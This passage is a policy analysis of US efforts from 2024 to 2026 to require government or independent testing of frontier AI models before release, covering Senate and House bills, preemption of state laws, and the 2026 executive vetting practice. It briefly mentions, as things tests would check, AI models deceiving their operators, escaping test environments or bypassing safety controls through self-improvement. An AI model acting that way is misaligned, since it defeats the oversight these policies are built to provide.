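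Schumer blamed the election result in a speech on 10 December 2024 (Congressional Record, 2024). He said that he and House Speaker Mike Johnson had agreed that committees should try to finish AI legislation by the end of the year, but that Senate Republicans then "chose to walk away". He had an obvious interest in giving this account, but the reporting from November supports part of it, since Republicans had won the Senate and could expect better terms by waiting until January.

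According to a review of the year by Axios (2024), Ted Cruz of Texas, the incoming Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, was among a few senators whose objections kept AI measures out of must-pass bills. He regarded even S. 4178 as an extension of the Democrats' approach to regulation, and in committee he proposed replacing it with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's AI order and anything similar. No other senator supported that amendment. Young said nobody had ever offered a substantive objection to the bill, and Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a letter supporting it.

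A compulsory program had little chance if a few holdouts could stop a voluntary one with that much support. Success in Schumer's talks would not have changed much for the evaluation clause either. The package under discussion that October would have boosted research and promoted guidelines, according to Bloomberg Law's *Year-End AI Bill Gains Momentum as Challenges in Congress Loom* (2024).

The other explanations are mostly inference. One is that the request named no committee, so each could leave it to another. But the Senate sent all three bills to the Commerce Committee, so testing clearly fell to that committee in practice. No one there had instructions to produce the framework.

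President Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order in January 2025 could have made legislation either more or less likely. It signaled that the White House did not want safety rules, and FedScoop contrasted the Hawley-Blumenthal bill with the president's approach. But it also ended the duty to report large training runs, which made a statute more necessary. The threat of revocation had earlier given supporters of S. 4178 a reason to hurry.

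Much of the debate in 2025 was about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters tried again with the defense bill late in the year and failed (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). These fights probably drew attention away from testing, but no senator is known to have given that as the reason. Hawley and Blumenthal still introduced their bill between the two attempts.

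Disagreement over whether to require tests at all seems the most important cause, though this too is a judgment. It would have held up a testing law even with more time, a single committee in charge and no election. Bill Foster, a House Democrat, complained to NOTUS that Republicans would not sign anything that might cost money or look like regulation. This was too sweeping, because Romney, Moran and Hawley, all Republicans, backed bills requiring tests. But only seven senators put their names to either bill on introduction, and both groups of sponsors had already retreated from licensing.

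### Did the roadmap cost time or save it?

The dates are the best evidence of the delay that critics complained about. The roadmap came out five months after the last forums and left the committees about seven months to act, with an election during that time. If the four senators had published it in January, S. 4178 might have reached the Senate floor before the campaign.

Nobody had told the committees to wait for the roadmap. Rounds said in January 2024 that they were meant to take the lead "from day one", according to Communications Daily's *Senate Committees Take Lead After Schumer Wraps up AI Forums* (2024). Cantwell introduced her bill and Romney's group sent its framework before the roadmap was published. A delay also matters less for compulsory testing than for S. 4178, since there is no sign that a testing requirement was close to passing in 2024.

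There is even less evidence that the roadmap helped bring about the later bills. Romney's group said it had based its bill on its own April framework, and the bill's findings cite a Senate hearing from September 2023. Hawley and Blumenthal had been working on the subject since 2023, and their bill doesn't mention the roadmap. The evaluation clause seems to have had little effect on either bill.

There is better evidence that the forums influenced Romney's group. In its letter, the group credited them with drawing attention to AI's risks and benefits. It also cited a statement that Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, had written for the eighth forum, as evidence that some AI models could help people make biological weapons. The group wanted compulsory tests for this danger, among others.

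## How do the bills and federal practice of 2026 answer the question?

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law requiring developers to test frontier models before release, but the executive branch had begun to review such models and had restricted access to models from two leading companies. Members of Congress had also written their most demanding proposals so far, including one that would bring back licensing.

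### A voluntary order and a forced withdrawal

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before release. The Al Habtoor Research Centre notes that the order expressly creates no licensing or pre-clearance requirement. According to Just Security, Trump couldn't lawfully have created one without a statute authorizing it.

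Ten days later the Commerce Department used its existing power over exports to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls limit foreign access to sensitive technology. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using one of the models, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's American customers lost access too, presumably because the company had no quick way to tell who was foreign. The models became available again on 1 July.

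OpenAI followed on 26 June, confirming that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

Several analysts concluded that the United States now had a de facto licensing system. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it an "involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and Lawfare made the same case in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. They argue that a developer may legally refuse to share a model but has to expect trouble from export controls if it does. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*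 adds that the administration reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" in early August and declined to publish it.

The licensing label fits OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's. OpenAI held back a model until the government was satisfied, much as a license applicant would. Anthropic had already released Fable 5 when the government acted, so Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system arbitrary and after the fact, "the worst version" of licensing. Export controls are also poorly suited to dangers such as a model escaping its developer's control, because they govern who gets access.

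*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) dates a voluntary accord to 29 September. It reports that by early December a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### The Senate's proposals

In the summer of 2026, incidents involving AI agents and accounts from whistleblowers put pressure on senators to act. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the negotiators wanted a federal power to block unsafe models and a duty of care for AI companies, and their draft would have overridden state AI laws.

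A duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, would address the evaluation clause indirectly. Congress wouldn't need to list the models that require testing, but a developer that released a dangerous model untested would struggle to show that it had been careful. However, a court or regulator usually decides what was reasonable after the harm has happened, so prevention would depend on the power to block releases.

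Two days after Stan's report, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate's leaders. They wrote that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent evaluation of models, and no weakening of state laws. They wanted models examined before internal use as well as before public release.

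Mark Warner (Democrat, Virginia) proposed a narrower bill that would have made early access compulsory starting 45 days before release, whereas the executive order asks for at most 30 days. Ted Cruz, now chair of the Commerce Committee, stopped it on 29 September, the day of the voluntary accord. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported a week later that Cruz wanted a role for "independent judges" in AI safety and thought a federal standard had to deal with the patchwork of state laws.

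Maria Cantwell, by then the committee's senior Democrat, published six principles on 7 October. Her 2024 bill had relied on voluntary standards, but she now wanted NIST to set standards for frontier models, the government and outside groups to test those models continuously, and auditors to confirm that developers complied. Models that had dangerous capabilities, or could improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls, would get closer review. Basing the strictest treatment on what a model can do is close to the roadmap's preferred approach. Continuous testing also partly addresses Mowshowitz's complaint that the senators had treated release as the dangerous moment.

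Cantwell published no bill text, and an aide told Roll Call that the enforcement mechanism would have to be worked out in later discussions. The principles therefore do not specify what happens when a model fails.

Adam Schiff (Democrat, California) introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies and said it would take legislation to bind all of them. According to Hashim and colleagues, the bill would require a developer to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organizations would do the testing. They see it as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. The bill also returns to the licensing that Romney's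 group and Hawley and Blumenthal had both dropped.

### From FRONTIER to SAFE in the House

The main House proposal started as a compromise between Jay Obernolte (Republican, California), who wanted to override state AI laws, and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts), who wanted more oversight of developers. Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have required developers to publish a safety report before deploying a new frontier model and submit to audits by organizations that CAISI licensed. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* puts the penalty at $1 million per violation and reports that some in industry found the audits too aggressive.

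In July the two turned the core of the draft into the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the bill's parts as transparency requirements, independent audits, incident reporting, an emergency authority and a narrower form of preemption. The list does not include testing each model before release. The post calls the act "a visibility bill at heart", though one with strong enforcement powers. The bill's duties begin when a developer trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, the figure from Biden's order.

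The July text is unusually specific about harm. Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition specifies how severe the harm must be but not how likely, and likelihood is harder to judge for a model that no one has yet released.

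Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, although she says they are still talking. The new version would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. It still has no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act would go further. Sara Jacobs (Democrat, California), Celeste Maloy (Republican, Utah) and Don Beyer (Democrat, Virginia) released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft by early December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

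CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They see the draft's slow timeline as its biggest problem. The secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the draft in mid-2027, regular testing would not begin until about the start of 2029.

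A smaller House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, addresses what the tests cover. Rep. Whitesides's office says the bill would require federal pre-deployment evaluations to check directly whether a model can do AI research on its own, and would let federal evaluators ask developers how much of their development work no human has reviewed.

| Proposal | Which models | Who tests | When | After a bad result |
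|---|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | "Covered frontier models" | The government, if the developer agrees | Up to 30 days before release | No power to block in the order; limited release or withdrawal in practice |
| Cantwell's principles | Frontier models, with closer review of dangerous ones | Government and outside groups | Continuously | Left open |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Independent verification organizations | Before release | No approval, so no release |
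| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier models | Government evaluators inside the company | Before internal use or release | Commerce can block the model |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Over 10^26 operations | Independent auditors, who check developers | No test tied to release | Emergency authority |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Advanced models | Independent verification organizations | Left to a new regulator | Government can block the model |

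None of these proposals was law in early December, and none was close. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that no AI bill had reached the House floor that year after leaving committee. The MONITOR Act was days old, the SAFE AI Act was still a draft, and the bill that Senate negotiators had expected in September was not among the three that Hashim and colleagues counted as serious. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, including Hawley and Blumenthal's. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

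### Too much power for Commerce?

In June, one department took a product off the market without publishing a standard that the product had failed, which gave opponents of licensing a good example. A law that let the Commerce Secretary block any model considered too dangerous could make such decisions routine, and a secretary could use the power to punish a company that had fallen out with the administration.

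Some of the worry is economic. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* predicts that government licensing would become a "competitive moat" for the existing leaders, and prefers standards that practitioners develop through experience. RANE warns that delays could help Chinese competitors.

Supporters can reply that the government already has this power and that a statute would limit it. Romney's bill capped a review at 90 days and allowed an appeal. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise due process, and Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the emergency authority as meant for "serious and immediate danger". This is a good reply to people who dislike what happened in June. It is less convincing to anyone who thinks the government should have no such power, and it depends on the wording,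 since "unacceptably dangerous" is not much of a limit.

Outside testers would somewhat limit the secretary's power, because the secretary would have to contend with their findings when deciding to block a model. But if the same department licenses the testers, as in the June draft, they have a reason to please it.

Whether testing requirements shield leading AI companies from competition depends largely on the compute threshold and who pays for the tests. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it tries to join the leaders. A high compute threshold exempts small companies until that point, and public funding for the tests would reduce the cost to them when they reach it.

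### Who gives way, Congress or the states?

California has a frontier AI law in force, and New York and Illinois have passed similar ones. Companies and many Republicans want a federal law to replace them, so that developers face one set of rules. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, backed the July FRONTIER Act for this reason. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, he favored uniform standards over "a fifty-state patchwork".

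The Institute for Law & AI opposed passing the June draft as written, although it thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The July bill narrowed preemption to three functions. By December none of the three leading bills overrode stronger state laws, and Jacobs describes her proposal as a minimum standard.

Under a federal floor, a developer may have to comply with federal law and several states' laws at once. The burden depends on how similar those laws are. OpenAI maintains that the three state laws share common requirements. If so, differences among them are a smaller problem for frontier safety than the word "patchwork" suggests, though Khan points out that state laws, the European code and federal practice differ in their definitions, thresholds and reporting formats.

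Her more serious concern is that developers could be free of the state rules before the federal ones work. Preemption can take effect on the day a law does, whereas a testing program takes years to build. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying preemption until the federal tests are running. The SAFE AI Act avoids it by not preempting stronger state laws, which makes its 18-month wait less dangerous.

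### Evaluators who run out of time

Khan's critique was about OpenAI's plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June. OpenAI proposed that CAISI evaluate frontier models before release and that developers be required to take part. But CAISI couldn't stop a release, whatever it found. The developer could also go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the strength of the requirement would depend on CAISI's staffing.

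Suppose five companies each release four models a year and one CAISI team needs 30 days to evaluate each model. The team can finish 12 of the 20 in a year. Under OpenAI's plan, the other eight would be released without a completed evaluation, which weakens safety. Under a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act, they would have to wait, so developers would have a strong reason to lobby for a bigger CAISI budget.

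A week after OpenAI, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modeled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed. By October it was circulating a draft bill among lawmakers, and safety advocates widely criticized the bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was.

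Hiring more staff would solve only part of the capacity problem. Khan notes that evaluators have no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of better AI), and that OpenAI's plan leaves CAISI to develop the methods with the companies it would be measuring. The plan also never defines "severe risk", although its evaluation and liability provisions depend on the term. Khan's warning about definitions cites a law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, officials still had not settled on a definition of the incidents that companies must report.

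Andrew Freedman of Fathom, whose endorsement of the July FRONTIER Act appears in Capitol Releases, wants to spread the work across a competitive market of independent verifiers because he thinks it can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules can. The shadow report's objection about lenient auditors would apply to this market. Khan doubts that the country needs such a market. Because there are only about five frontier developers, she thinks government testing might be both faster and more independent than building a new industry.

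Cantwell's aide suggested dividing the tests by subject. Government specialists would test whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons, which calls for national security expertise. Outside groups could test whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. That seems sensible, since the government's classified knowledge is little help in studying deception. But Khan cautions that even where such knowledge is relevant, it is hard to use. Agencies would first need clearances and data-sharing arrangements that don't yet exist in usable form.
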